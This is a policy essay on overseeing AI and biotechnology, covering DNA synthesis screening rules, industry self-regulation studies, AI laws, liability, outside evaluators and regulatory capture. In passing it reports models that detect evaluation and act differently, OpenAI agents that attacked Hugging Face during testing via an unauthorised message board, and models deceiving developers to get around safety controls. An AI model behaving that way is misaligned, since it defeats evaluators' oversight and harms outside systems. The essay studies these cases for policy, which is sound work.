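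American testing is a poor substitute as public evidence, because the Trump administration declined to publish the framework it uses for AI security. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that organisations on both the left and the right asked for the framework's release.

Testers with full access can still reach the wrong conclusion about a model. Rost points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. A developer could then keep a promise to allow outside tests, and the testers could report honestly, while the model behaved differently in normal use.

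### Voluntary gene synthesis screening

DNA makers have a longer record of voluntary safety commitments than AI developers. A group of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common protocol for screening orders and customers. By the consortium's own estimate, its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That is impressive for a voluntary scheme, but an attacker could still turn to the companies that hold the other 20%.

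The protocol requires members to compare each order with known pathogens and toxins. If an order raises concerns, the company looks into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Jason Gammack, who runs Ansa Biotechnologies, a DNA maker that screens its own orders, calls this useful but "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He says companies agreed on how responsible providers should behave and then asked one another to comply. Screening costs money and delays orders, and he expects that some provider will eventually decide the revenue matters more.

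Gammack has a commercial reason to say this, because a law would impose the same costs on competitors that do not screen. But he is also admitting a weakness in a system his own company uses, and he would gain little by exaggerating it. He adds that even companies that follow the protocol must sometimes judge subjectively who counts as a legitimate customer. Two honest providers could reach different conclusions about the same customer, and an outsider would have no agreed standard for deciding which had failed.

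In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024, 36 of 38 providers shipped fragments of a dangerous virus.

A company can keep its promise to screen orders and still miss a dangerous one. Gammack expects screening based on known pathogens to become less reliable as AI helps biologists design sequences that look less like anything in nature. A promise that was adequate when companies made it can therefore become inadequate even if they keep it. Providers could update the protocol together, but those outside the consortium would be free to ignore the new version. The US screening policy of November 2026 covers only federally funded buyers, so much of the market still depends on voluntary screening.

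### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

AI commitments are too recent for a long-term study, and the effect of DNA screening is hard to measure because very few people try to order dangerous DNA. The chemical industry offers a longer record, with outcomes that researchers can count. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry feared strict new laws as well as further disasters, and in 1988 its American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to accept codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing for emergencies. In its early years the programme had no outside inspectors, and the association did not expel companies for ignoring the codes.

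In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database in which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals, and weighted the emissions by toxicity. They compared each factory with others of similar size in the same industry, and followed members and non-members of the programme from before it started until the mid-1990s.

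Before the programme started, the companies that joined it polluted more than comparable companies outside it. Afterwards, they did not improve faster than non-members, and some results suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that an industry has difficulty regulating itself without explicit sanctions, because some members will benefit from the programme's good reputation without doing the work.

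The researchers could not assign companies to the programme at random, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the study did not measure. If the programme also led non-members to clean up, comparing the two groups would underestimate its benefits. The factories also reported their own emissions, although the law required them to.

Later studies of pollution mostly reached the same conclusion. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, studied a longer period and tried to correct for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. They estimated that plants in the programme released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than similar plants outside it. Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, compared four trade association programmes and found evidence that the threat of expulsion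 helps keep out companies that would join only for the reputation.

The same researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, estimated in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by roughly two-thirds. The voluntary programme therefore seems to have succeeded on safety but failed on pollution.

One plausible reason is that companies suffer more from their own accidents than from their pollution. An explosion can kill a company's workers and destroy its plant, while pollution mostly harms people living nearby. If this is right, membership may have helped companies prevent accidents, which they already had good reason to do, by giving them better procedures and a chance to learn from each other.

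### Which promises companies keep

These cases differ too much to prove what makes companies keep their word, but they suggest that companies do so more often when the promise matches their own interests. An AI developer has a strong interest in preventing small accidents, since a model that attacks another company brings lawsuits and bad publicity. It has less reason to guard against a pandemic that one of its customers might cause, because outsiders would bear nearly all the harm. In that respect, the worst risks from both AI and biotechnology look more like the chemical industry's pollution than its explosions.

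Precise promises also work better, partly because they are harder to evade. After the Seoul deadline, anyone could identify the companies without a framework, but critics have no definite way to show that a company has broken a promise to empower safety staff. Precision can, however, encourage companies to do what is easily counted, such as publishing a framework, which is easier than stopping development of a profitable model.

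Membership of an industry body is a less reliable sign that a company will keep its commitments. Frontier Model Forum members scored best on the White House commitments, but they are also large companies with plenty of staff to write the documents that earned the points. Members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable non-members. Joining a group seems to help most when the group can punish or expel members, but a company expelled from the gene synthesis consortium could still sell DNA.

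Outside checks help only if the company cannot easily avoid them. King and Lenox could assess Responsible Care because a law required factories to report their emissions whether or not they belonged to the programme. Wang and colleagues had to rely on what AI companies chose to publish, and the UK institute could test only the models it received. In the mid-2000s the chemical industry's American trade association began to require its members to have outside auditors certify their management systems.

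## What does outside oversight add?

A trade association can make its members hire auditors, but it has no power over non-members. A government can require audits of every company in its jurisdiction, penalise those that don't comply and demand information that companies would rather keep private. How much these powers help depends on how well they fit the way the harm would happen.

| Route to harm | Instrument | What changes for the developer |
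|---|---|---|
| Misuse by others | Checks on customers and orders | It learns who is buying and why, and may not supply a buyer who fails the checks |
| Separate decisions | Review or licensing | It cannot go ahead on its own judgement alone |
| Competition | Common binding rules, and liability for harm | It loses less business by being careful and gains less by rushing |
| Accidents | Inspection and incident reporting | It learns from other developers' failures and finds it harder to hide its own |

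Customer checks matter because the same order can come from a vaccine researcher or an attacker. A supplier cannot see what its customer has bought elsewhere, so some misuse will be visible only to a body that collects information from several suppliers.

Outside review forces an optimistic developer to persuade somebody else, and its value depends on who that is. A single licensing official would end the unilateralist's curse, but the outcome would then depend on that official's errors. A panel voting by majority would make fewer mistakes, provided its members judged independently.

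One company's incident report can help other companies, as when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its old tests. OpenAI made that disclosure voluntarily, but a legal duty to report would also cover companies that prefer to stay silent.

### The US gene synthesis policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), which makes DNA screening a condition of federal research money. NTI explains that anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences research, directly or through another recipient, will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified "Adherent Suppliers". They will also have to buy benchtop synthesisers, the machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, from these suppliers. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, according to 王, and will be in full force in October 2027.

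To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. It must use a screening system verified by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

The 50-nucleotide threshold is a compromise. There are 4<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, possible sequences of that length, so an exact match with a dangerous virus is very unlikely to be a coincidence, although a harmless relative of the virus may share the sequence. A much lower threshold would bring many routine orders into the system, because biologists order huge numbers of shorter pieces, such as the primers used in PCR tests, which are usually about 20 nucleotides long.

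The threshold also leaves a gap. According to 王, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Science* that an attacker could order many short fragments from different suppliers and join them. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds DNA security, write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that new assembly techniques have made gene-length screening insufficient on its own. They call NSTM-6 a big step, but say that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate without further fixes, and that screening could one day become less reliable than they had hoped.

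A 2024 federal framework had also made screening a condition of research funding. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suppliers were to check sequences in stretches of 200 nucleotides, a length due to fall to 50 in October 2026, and could choose their own screening tools. NSTM-6 relies less on trusting suppliers. NIST will maintain the list of worrying sequences and test both screening systems and suppliers with simulated attacks. Verified screening systems will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

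The rules for benchtop machines are stricter too. A new machine must block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. But Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that many machines are already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins, but does not require them to. She adds that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

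A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a reason to watch their own staff. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Under that law, private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers, so an employee who knows a certificate is false has a financial reason to report it.

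Much of this depends on NIST, whose duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said that NIST has a lot to do in little time and may not get the money. A later administration could also revise the policy without asking Congress.

### Buyers without federal money

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may decide to screen every order, because running two systems is awkward, but nothing requires them to. A supplier that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening.

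Two bills in Congress would go further. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced one of them, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), on 29 January 2026. It would cover every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, whoever pays for them. The Department of Commerce would have a year to write binding rules and would have to update them at least every two years.

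S. 3741 also addresses attackers who split their orders. Suppliers could submit information about suspicious orders to a shared system that protects customers' privacy and looks for fragments bought from different companies. Auditors would test suppliers at random intervals, and suppliers that kept failing would lose their certification. To limit the burden on honest customers, the bill allows quicker review for universities and other institutions with a good record, and exempts clearly harmless products from customer checks.

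The Attorney General could sue violators for up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company. If a company had a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, its expected penalty would be at most $75,000, which might be less than the cost of employing one person to investigate flagged orders. The bill's other sanctions may matter more. A court could order the company to stop, and customers with federal funding could no longer buy from it.

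The House bill, H.R. 10197, has bipartisan support, and its stated aim is to improve the security of DNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". Its sponsors introduced it on 31 August, and it went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th) Congressional Activities*, 2026). ChinaTalk describes a House bill by August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan, which may be this one, as narrower than the Senate bill.

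Neither bill had become law by 12 November, when NTI urged their sponsors to merge them and aim to pass the result early in the next Congress. Unpassed bills expire when this Congress ends in January 2027, so supporters would have to reintroduce them. NTI also wants the merged bill to cover American suppliers' foreign customers. S. 3741 would not apply to a Boston company that sold only abroad.

Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, argue for one standard across the market so that careful suppliers no longer lose business to careless ones. They cite a British analysis that estimated £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening. Such an estimate depends heavily on a guess about how many attacks would happen without screening, but screening is cheap enough to be worth its cost even if that number is not very high.

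An American law would still leave foreign suppliers free to sell to foreign buyers. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that access to the American market could persuade many foreign companies to screen orders without a treaty. This incentive would not work on a supplier with no American customers.

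### Executive Order 14292 and research on dangerous pathogens

NSTM-6 and the 2026 ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research both come from Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed on 5 May 2025. The order suspended federal funding for such research until a new policy was ready. It gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the DNA framework and 120 days to replace the research rules. NSTM-6 arrived 15 months late and the research policy more than 10 months late.

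The order also called for a strategy to cover dangerous research and DNA purchases that involve no federal money, and for proposed legislation if the government lacked the power to act. Presidents can attach conditions to federal grants fairly easily, but they generally need Congress to regulate private laboratories.

The research policy changes who decides whether a dangerous experiment goes ahead. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026) explains that institutions with federal life sciences funding must now assess all their proposed and current life sciences research, whichever organism it involves. Earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens. A project that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research can receive funding only after the institution and the government have weighed its risks and benefits and planned how to reduce the risks.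 An independent government-wide body must also review it.

This review comes much earlier than the one of the H5N1 papers in 2011, when the experiments were over and the advisory board could only make recommendations. It also reduces the danger that one optimistic laboratory will decide for everyone, at least among laboratories that want federal money. But scientists and their institutions must first recognise that a project may be dangerous. They can be penalised for certifying a project falsely, including by losing funding for up to five years, but if they honestly fail to foresee a danger, the project may still never reach the independent reviewers.

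Private laboratories face one binding set of rules, the Federal Select Agent Program. Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer listed pathogens and toxins must register with the government. The FBI checks the people who will have access, federal inspectors visit the laboratories, and the laboratories must report any theft, loss or release. These rules cover accidents and misuse regardless of who funds the work, but because they apply only to listed agents, they can miss a dangerous organism that nobody has made before.

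### AI laws in Europe and the United States

AI has no close equivalent of the Select Agent Program that would require developers to get permission before starting work. The laws adopted so far mostly require developers to assess their own models and report the results.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) goes furthest. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers of these models must test them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

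California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its first version would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers dropped the ban when they brought the Act closer to California's law. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315.

| | What developers disclose | Who checks | Can anyone block a release? |
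|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documents and serious incidents to the authorities; a summary of training data to the public | The Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents, test models and appoint outside experts | No permission needed beforehand, but the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each new model to the public; incidents and summaries of risks from internal use to the state | The Attorney General can sue, but no agency has to test models | No |
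| New York, RAISE Act | A safety framework and model reports to the public; incidents to the state within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, with lawsuits by the Attorney General | No |

The penalties also differ greatly. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while the EU can fine one up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of $40 billion, the EU maximum is $1.2 billion. A fine that large could exceed the profit from releasing a model a few weeks early, but a $1 million fine almost certainly could not.

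Under SB 53, a company can choose what to put in its safety framework, but once it has published the framework, the state can penalise it for failing to comply or for making false statements about its risks. A company that finds its own rules too demanding can rewrite them, but it has to publish the change and its reasons.

SB 53 will collect few reports of near misses, from which engineers learn a great deal, because its definition of an incident mainly covers injuries. A developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so it is debatable whether the law required a report.

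### Liability

Liability applies after harm has occurred, when a court makes the developer who caused it pay. The prospect of paying can make developers more careful beforehand, without an official having to work out which precautions are needed. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, but under strict liability the developer pays even if it was careful.

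The European Union has moved some way towards strict liability. A revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove negligence, and a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

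Lawsuits work poorly against the largest harms because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is well worth taking because it prevents an expected $1 billion of harm. But a company worth $20 billion can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves it an expected $20 million. A company that cared only about money would not pay for it, even under strict liability.

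The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that when an AI system causes limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, courts should add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. The developer would then pay for that risk while it still had the money. The attack on Hugging Face would be a natural test case, although a court would have to estimate the cost of a disaster that didn't happen.

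Liability also requires someone to trace the harm to its source. AI agents leave detailed logs, so harm from AI may often be traceable, at least when the developer keeps the logs and a court can obtain them. Harm from pathogens is much harder to trace. Scientists still disagree about where the 1977 influenza came from, and no victim could have proved in court which institution was to blame.

### Third-party evaluators

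Regulators often lack the staff to test every model, so they may rely on outside evaluators. These evaluators are most useful when they have access to the relevant information, do not depend on the developer for income, and can publish unfavorable findings.

Outside evaluators have gained more access. METR and Redwood Research read internal records after the Hugging Face attack, and SecureBio reviewed the full chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, including the parts hidden from the public. Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* quotes SecureBio calling its review "the first of its kind". A reviewer who has read the hidden parts can tell the public whether they support the company's conclusions. But in these cases the developer chose to grant access and agreed with the evaluators on what they would examine.

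A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, provides strong evidence on how funding affects oversight. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that under this system auditors reported 7% of plants exceeding the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

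The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. Measuring a chimney's emissions is also easier than judging whether an AI model could help to build a weapon. An AI evaluator therefore has more room to please a client, which probably makes independence more important. The voluntary White House Accord lets each company hire its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but charities may not be able to fund evaluators on the scale that a legal requirement would need.

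Confidentiality agreements can limit what evaluators publish. METR said in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, which was unusual for its reports. Companies have good reasons to check for trade secrets and dangerous details. A law could let companies remove those while guaranteeing evaluators the right to publish their overall conclusions and send their full findings to a regulator.

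### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who know where the problems are. News emerged in early October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. All three had publicly expressed alarm about AI.

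Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In posts quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. The three researchers warned that their dismissal would frighten colleagues, and asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators and to set out clearly how staff may work with them.

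OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also claimed to have found a serious breach of trust beyond what their letter described, but did not say what it was. The company agreed with the letter's recommendation on monitoring, said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and promised details within weeks.

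The public evidence does not settle who is right. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (thezvi), thinks OpenAI's history made it reasonable to suspect a pretext, but says the company's statement does not show whether the dismissals were justified. He accepts that a company may have legal and ethical reasons for not explaining a dismissal, and points out that OpenAI would have endorsed the letter's requests whether or not it meant to honour them. Employers have to be able to punish real leaks. But if staff cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are allowed, the cautious ones will say less, even if the company never meant to silence them.

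The law gives limited protection to staff who report dangers. SB 53 bars retaliation against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state Attorney General, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. METR is a private non-profit, so reporting the same danger to it would not clearly be protected. Legislators could protect reports to approved evaluators in the same way as reports to a regulator.

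### Evidence that enforcement matters

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested whether government enforcement affects how well companies regulate themselves. They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to police themselves under an Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. Short and Toffel examined which facilities then improved their compliance.

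Facilities were more likely to keep their commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor record were significantly less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can draw on a company's own sense of obligation but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

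The findings about threats and surveillance may seem to contradict each other, but a company that volunteers may want to improve, while one that signs under threat may only want the threat to go away. Regular inspections would then help the willing company by showing that its rivals cannot cheat unnoticed.

The facilities were not assigned to the programme at random, and regulators choose whom to inspect, so other differences between the facilities could explain part of the result. A randomised study by David Levine, Toffel and Matthew Johnson, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (2012), gives some reassurance. California's workplace safety agency had picked some businesses for inspection by lottery, and injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected businesses compared with similar ones it had not picked.

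These results apply best to routine laboratory safety, where inspectors know what to look for and can visit often. They also suggest that a voluntary pledge is unlikely to reform DNA suppliers with a record of carelessness. The results apply less well to frontier AI, because the Clean Air Act set standards that inspectors could check, while AI developers still write many of their own. Both studies also measured common problems, so they provide little evidence on whether inspections prevent events that may happen once in a century.

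Aviation shows what inspection and reporting can achieve over decades. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024) that the worldwide risk of death on a commercial flight fell from one per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, radar and training account for some of this decline, and nobody can isolate regulation's share. But regulators certify each aircraft design before it carries passengers, and independent investigators publish the causes of crashes so that every airline can learn from them.

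One part of the system grew out of a missed warning. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had descended too early after misunderstanding their instructions. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn those at other airlines.

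The United States responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected reports of mistakes and near misses since 1976. Pilots and controllers send the reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The system excludes crimes and accidents, so nobody can use it to escape responsibility for a crash.

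Laboratories could adopt this arrangement with few changes, since fear of blame is a main reason staff hide small accidents. AI companies could use it for cases like OpenAI's unauthorised message board, which some employees had noticed weeks before the attack. It would work less well for details that could help an attacker, because only a restricted group could see them. Airlines also benefit from each other's safety, because one airline's crash frightens other airlines' passengers too, whereas an AI developer may fear that a report about its agents will reveal their capabilities to rivals.

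## When does outside oversight fail or do harm?

Overseers, like developers, need more than good intentions. A regulator may want to prevent disasters but know too little, or depend too much on the companies it is supposed to check. It may also use its powers for other purposes. NASA has no airline to protect when it collects pilots' reports, but few overseers are so well placed.

### Regulatory capture

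In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers with their own money under a federal agency's supervision. Industry would provide most of the new body's money, which would pay for scarce experts and large amounts of computing power. Independent experts would sit on the board. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

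By September the government had dropped out of the plan. OpenAI confirmed on the 15th that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month The Information, a technology news site, reported that the three companies hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight. They had wanted federal supervision, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The body would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The reports did not explain what it could do to a company that ignored its standards.

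In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company, compares the largest developers to a cartel. He accuses them of using fear to win an exemption from competition law, so that they can write everyone else's rules and decide how fast the technology advances. He cites the credit-rating industry as a precedent. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings for its own rules and gave official status to three firms. It never published criteria for other firms to qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. Gomez has a commercial interest, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises, but he agrees that AI needs guardrails.

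David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, at first thought Hassabis's idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). By August he was calling it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for their licences. He predicted that it would end in "pure regulatory capture", as quoted in *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), an article that strongly favours him. In 2025 he had already accused Anthropic of promoting state regulation that harmed start-ups.

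The usual explanation for that harm is that compliance has fixed costs. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative column that defends Sacks, points out that a large company can easily afford an audit that a start-up cannot. An audit that costs $5 million a year, for example, takes 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales, but 25% of the revenue of one with $20 million. A large company may therefore gain from a rule that costs it money, if the rule costs its rivals more. The column's historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never let a new company into the main long-distance market.

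Lobbying records fit this account. In *Companies don't always oppose regulation*, Klement describes a study by the economists Luca Macedoni and Ariel Weinberger of American companies' lobbying between 1999 and 2020. About two-thirds of the lobbying reports that clearly took a side supported the regulation. Larger companies and those with a bigger market share were more often in favour. But large companies may also support rules because they have more to lose when a careless competitor discredits the whole industry, so the pattern does not prove that they want to keep rivals out.

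Thresholds that exempt smaller companies answer much of the argument about fixed costs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to Sacks in 2025 that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier. A company that can pay for the computing power to train a frontier model can usually pay for an audit as well. Someone must still decide where the frontier begins, though, and established companies could push for a definition that catches a particular rival. Sacks suspects that the real target is open-weight models. In Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026), he warns that voluntary standards could later become compulsory and put those models at a disadvantage.

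The other reply is to change how oversight is funded. Three former officials and policy experts argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that only "neutral, non-industry money" should pay for defining what counts as safe. AI companies could instead pay for shared testing equipment. A law could also make the companies pay into a fund that a public body controls, which is roughly how the researchers in Gujarat paid their auditors.

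Rules about who sits on the board seem to help less. Public representatives must outnumber industry ones on FINRA's board, yet critics still find FINRA lenient. Kahn cites a consultancy, SLCG, which found that FINRA gave no firm its new "restricted" label in the first year it could, although at least 13 brokerages deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it isn't neutral. But a former head of enforcement at FINRA has said that some large brokerages find an occasional fine cheaper than obeying the rules.

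### Ignorance and early rules

A regulator with no ties to industry may not understand what it regulates. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most of the researchers who could evaluate a frontier model work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* reports that US House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the developers to know the details, and concluded that the companies should agree on standards together with the government.

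Attempts to avoid capture can make this problem worse. According to Kahn, the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead the federal centre that tests AI models in 2026 because he had worked for Anthropic. His replacement resigned after about three months. An agency that refuses to hire from the leading companies rules out many of the people who know what to check.

Regulators who know too little may also write a rule too early and then find it hard to change. In 2018 the European Union's highest court ruled that crops made with new gene-editing methods such as CRISPR had to meet all the requirements of a 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms. The directive was written about a decade before biologists developed CRISPR editing. It exempted older methods that use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, so the more precise technique faced the stricter rules.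 The European Commission did not propose separate, lighter rules for many of these crops until 2023.

AI rules could go out of date faster. Britain's AI Security Institute warned in October 2026 that risks were emerging earlier, while companies were still developing their models. A law that required tests only before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's own testing.

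Waiting until regulators know enough is also risky. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that mature risk management for AI could take decades to develop. Regulators of nuclear plants can estimate the chance of damage to a reactor core because they know what they are trying to prevent. Nobody can make such estimates for AI yet, partly because the systems that cause the most concern do not exist. If governments insist on solid evidence that a model can help to make weapons before acting, they may get it only once such a model is available.

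Karnofsky proposes that companies develop safety practices the way software companies develop a new product, by publishing an early version, using it and fixing what is wrong. He was thinking mainly of companies' own commitments, but he advises policymakers to encourage constant revision too, instead of choosing between detailed regulation and delay. He also suggests that critics spend less time on whether an early framework is rigorous and more on how often the company revises it, and whether the company lists the open questions and eventually answers them.

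This is good advice for mistakes that people can notice and correct, but it offers much less protection against a first pandemic or the theft of a model's weights. A developer that can easily strengthen its framework can also weaken it, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its promise to pause. (Karnofsky later joined Anthropic.) Revisions are therefore safer when someone else must approve them, or at least when the developer must explain them publicly.

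Some governments have begun to apply this approach. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute plans to work out good practice with developers before using it to inform formal standards. It can do so because it has tested frontier models for three years. A public body can therefore acquire expertise if it has money, time and access. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, argues that a slowdown in AI development would be most useful as a chance for governments to build that expertise.

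### When the work moves abroad

Strict rules in one country may push dangerous work into another. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stop developing genetically modified crops only for the European market. The research continued under American rules. BASF blamed a lack of acceptance among European consumers, farmers and politicians, so regulation was only part of the reason for the move.

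A move like this can cancel the benefit of a rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's new rules halve the risk from the laboratories that stay, but a fifth of the work moves to a place where it is three times as risky as before. If the total risk was 1 before the rules, it is now 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1. Since a pandemic would cross borders, the stricter country would be no safer.

In AI, the worry is mostly that oversight will help China overtake the United States. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes Sacks as saying in June 2026 that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". With a lead that short, the effect of oversight depends on whether it delays research or only releases. A company can keep training its next model while officials test the last one, so a 30-day review before each release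 need not slow its research by 30 days each time. A rule that restricted training itself would shrink the lead more.

Strict rules don't always drive work away. Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily banned recombinant DNA research in the 1970s and later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Harvard and MIT had a lot to do with that, but local regulation did not prevent it.

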